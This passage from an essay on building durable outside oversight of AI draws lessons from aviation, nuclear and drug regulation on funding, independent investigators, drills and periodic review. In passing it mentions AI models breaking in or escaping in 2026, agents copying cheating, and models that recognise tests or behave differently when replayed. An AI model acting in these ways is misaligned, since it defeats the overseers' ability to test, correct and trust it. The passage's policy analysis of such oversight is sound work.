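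Britain has expertise but lacks comparable legal power. Its AI Security Institute has offered companies independent evaluations. In November 2026 it warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that no reliable proof exists that they will work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). But the government wants an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

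That agreement would be the Manchester Compact, which Prime Minister Andy Burnham hopes to conclude while Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
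- AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The third aim comes closest to lasting oversight, but the G20 is poorly suited to provide it. The G20 has no permanent staff, its agreements usually have no legal force, and its presidency passes to another country every year. Unless the compact assigns the checking to a permanent body, nobody will be responsible for continuing it after 2027.

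The British and American institutes have already changed their names. Britain's was the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. The US Commerce Department set up its own AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. The National Research Council names a change of mission as one way a commitment to safety declines. But a new name is weak evidence of a new mission, and the British institute was still testing in 2026 whether models would take unsanctioned actions.

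Anthropic has tried to build lasting oversight into its ownership structure. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial stake in the company, can elect a majority of the board. That power has no end date, but when Anthropic first described the trust in 2023, it said a large enough majority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. Anthropic intended this as a fail-safe in case the experiment went badly, but shareholders could also use it to remove a trust that was working as intended if they disliked the results.

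The trust also chooses directors but does not inspect anything. While the trust was in place, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. The trustees may have found the reasons convincing, so this does not show that they failed. But outsiders cannot tell whether the trust has ever stopped the company from doing something it wanted to do.

### How far aviation is a guide

Aviation is the best example of a dangerous industry that became much safer under outside oversight. This was easier because crashes happened often enough for investigators to learn a great deal from them, and after each one, however terrible, the rest of the industry could still apply the lessons. Aircraft designs also stay in use for a long time, so what investigators learn from one crash can apply to planes still in service. When they learned in 2000 how a jackscrew could wear out, airlines were still flying many aircraft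 with the same part.

AI changes faster than investigators usually work. The inquiry into the Potomac collision took about a year, and an AI company may replace the model involved in an incident before an inquiry that long ends. A lesson about one model's behavior may not hold for the next. Lessons about organizations should last longer, because failing to get a warning to someone with the power to act on it is as dangerous with a new model as with an old one.

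The submarine comparison has a similar limit. The Navy's program has one fixed purpose, and sea pressure at a given depth never changes, so a signed weld record means the same now as it did in 1966. A safety test that a model passed in 2024 may mean much less when a newer model can recognize it as a test. The Navy also owns the submarines it certifies, whereas an AI regulator has to deal with companies that can lobby, sue or keep a model out of the regulator's market.

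The most serious difference from aviation is that the worst AI failure might be unrecoverable. Suppose the chance of such a failure starts at 1% a year (an illustrative figure) and halves every ten years, as airline risk did. The chance that it ever happens would be about 13%, with most of that risk in the first 20 years. Passengers could accept a similar pattern in flying because the industry recovered from each crash. To hold the total chance to about 1%, the yearly risk would have to halve every eight months. Learning at aviation's pace would be far too slow unless the initial risk were much lower.

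Other features of AI make oversight easier. Smaller failures, such as the break-ins of 2026, are common, so investigators can learn from them without a catastrophe. But as with near misses, people may take the wrong lesson from an escape that did little harm.

Investigators can also rerun the same model with one detail changed, which they could never do with a crew, and repeat the experiment thousands of times, as Vaid did with agents that copied cheating. This requires a company to keep the model and complete logs, and somebody to search the logs more thoroughly than Anthropic did at first. A model might also behave differently if it detects the replay.

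AI may make inspection much cheaper, and Anthropic's automated check was also far better than people at catching dangerous commands. The gain could be smaller when one AI system inspects another. Two checks that each miss 10% of problems will together miss 1% if their mistakes are unrelated, but still 10% if they share all their blind spots, perhaps because the same company trained both. An oversight body that relied on a company's own models for its inspections would also add a new kind of dependence on industry to the existing one.

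### Paying for upkeep

The nuclear cleanup office shows what can happen to an overseer when its staffing depends on one year's politics. One remedy is to fund the overseer in advance. If 160 specialists each cost €150,000 a year, the overseer would need €24 million annually to employ them. A fund of €800 million that earned 3% a year above inflation could cover that indefinitely.

The overseer would have to be able to spend the fund without seeking approval. Electricity customers paid for decades into a federal fund for nuclear waste, but Congress kept control over spending, and the country still has no permanent repository for spent fuel from power plants. However, an overseer whose budget nobody can cut is also harder to discipline if it becomes lazy or captured. Regular outside audits would reduce this problem without putting the whole budget at risk.

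A levy on AI companies would be easier to raise than an endowment. Since 1992, US drug companies have paid fees that help fund the FDA's reviews of new drugs, and Congress has renewed the fees every five years. The companies want the renewals because they cannot sell a new drug without a review. That interest also gives them influence over how the reviews work, so whoever sets the levy should not let AI companies negotiate how inspectors spend it.

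The budget should also cover everything the written rules require. This policy prevented decline in Lyneis and Madnick's simulation. An AI oversight institution would count the inspections its rules require and budget for all of them, even if it skipped some the year before.

### Investigators who do not regulate

The NTSB has no power to regulate airlines, which is one reason it can criticize the FAA, as it did after the Alaska Airlines crash and the Potomac collision. If the FAA alone had investigated, it would have had to judge its own decisions. No comparable body exists for AI, and much of what the public knows about the 2026 break-ins comes from the companies whose models were responsible.

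A separate investigator could also get more candid answers than an enforcer. Pilots reported far more near-collisions while they had immunity, and companies facing a fine of 3% of revenue will send their replies through lawyers. Immunity lets some careless conduct go unpunished, so it would make sense to protect prompt, honest reports but not concealment.

The NTSB's weakness is that others can ignore its advice, as the FAA did when the NTSB asked for equipment that displays nearby air traffic. An agency that investigates AI incidents would have more effect if the regulator had to answer each recommendation publicly by a deadline and explain any refusal.

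### Drills, audits and published measures

FDA inspections halted the decay of quality routines in drug factories, and the Navy's auditors found slipping standards before they led to the loss of a submarine. AI overseers could run tests as well as read documents. They could give a company an unannounced order to halt a harmless run and time how long it takes, or plant a dangerous action in an agent's work and see who notices. Choosing some inspection dates at random would also let researchers measure how fast safeguards weaken between visits, which they could not do properly with the FDA's schedule.

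Drills can go wrong, though, as the British institute's tests did, so an overseer needs containment at least as good as that of the companies it inspects. Companies may also learn to pass a familiar drill, so the overseer has to keep inventing new ones, and the staff who can do that are the hardest to hire.

Publishing the results would let outsiders see a decline before an accident. Useful figures include the time from an alert to a halt and the share of planted problems that staff catch. Neither measures danger directly, and either can mislead once companies compete to improve it. Exact details of a weakness would also help attackers, so some results would have to come out late or in summary form.

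Improvements can also end a monitoring record. At a radioactive waste site near Niagara Falls, a plan for a larger protective cap would have removed 13 nearby sampling points, so a leak would have traveled farther before anyone detected it. AI companies face the same problem when they replace a monitoring system. Running both systems together for a while would show whether a change in the numbers came from safer work or only from a different way of counting.

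### Renewal without a cliff

Rules for AI will become obsolete quickly, so somebody has to revise them on a schedule. The National Academies quote a similar proposal from a 1998 Canadian panel on nuclear waste, which recommended an independent agency that would face regular public review, preferably by parliament. Such reviews force a busy government to examine a danger that is attracting little attention.

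Each review is also a chance to weaken or end the institution. The risk adds up if the institution closes whenever a vote fails:

| Chance of surviving each vote | A vote every five years, after 50 years | A vote every year, after 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 60% | 8% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% |

A safety program can lapse without anyone having to argue that the danger has passed. In July 2023, US security inspections of high-risk chemical plants stopped because Congress did not renew the legal authority for them in time.

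It is safer for the existing rules and funding to continue until lawmakers pass a replacement. Lawmakers can still abolish the institution, but only by openly voting to do so. But bad rules would also survive by default, and a captured regulator would be as protected as a good one. A compromise would let technical requirements expire every few years while the powers to inspect, investigate and order a halt continue. The requirements that new models are most likely to make obsolete would then be reviewed regularly. If a deadline was missed, inspectors would have outdated tests, but they could still enter the building.
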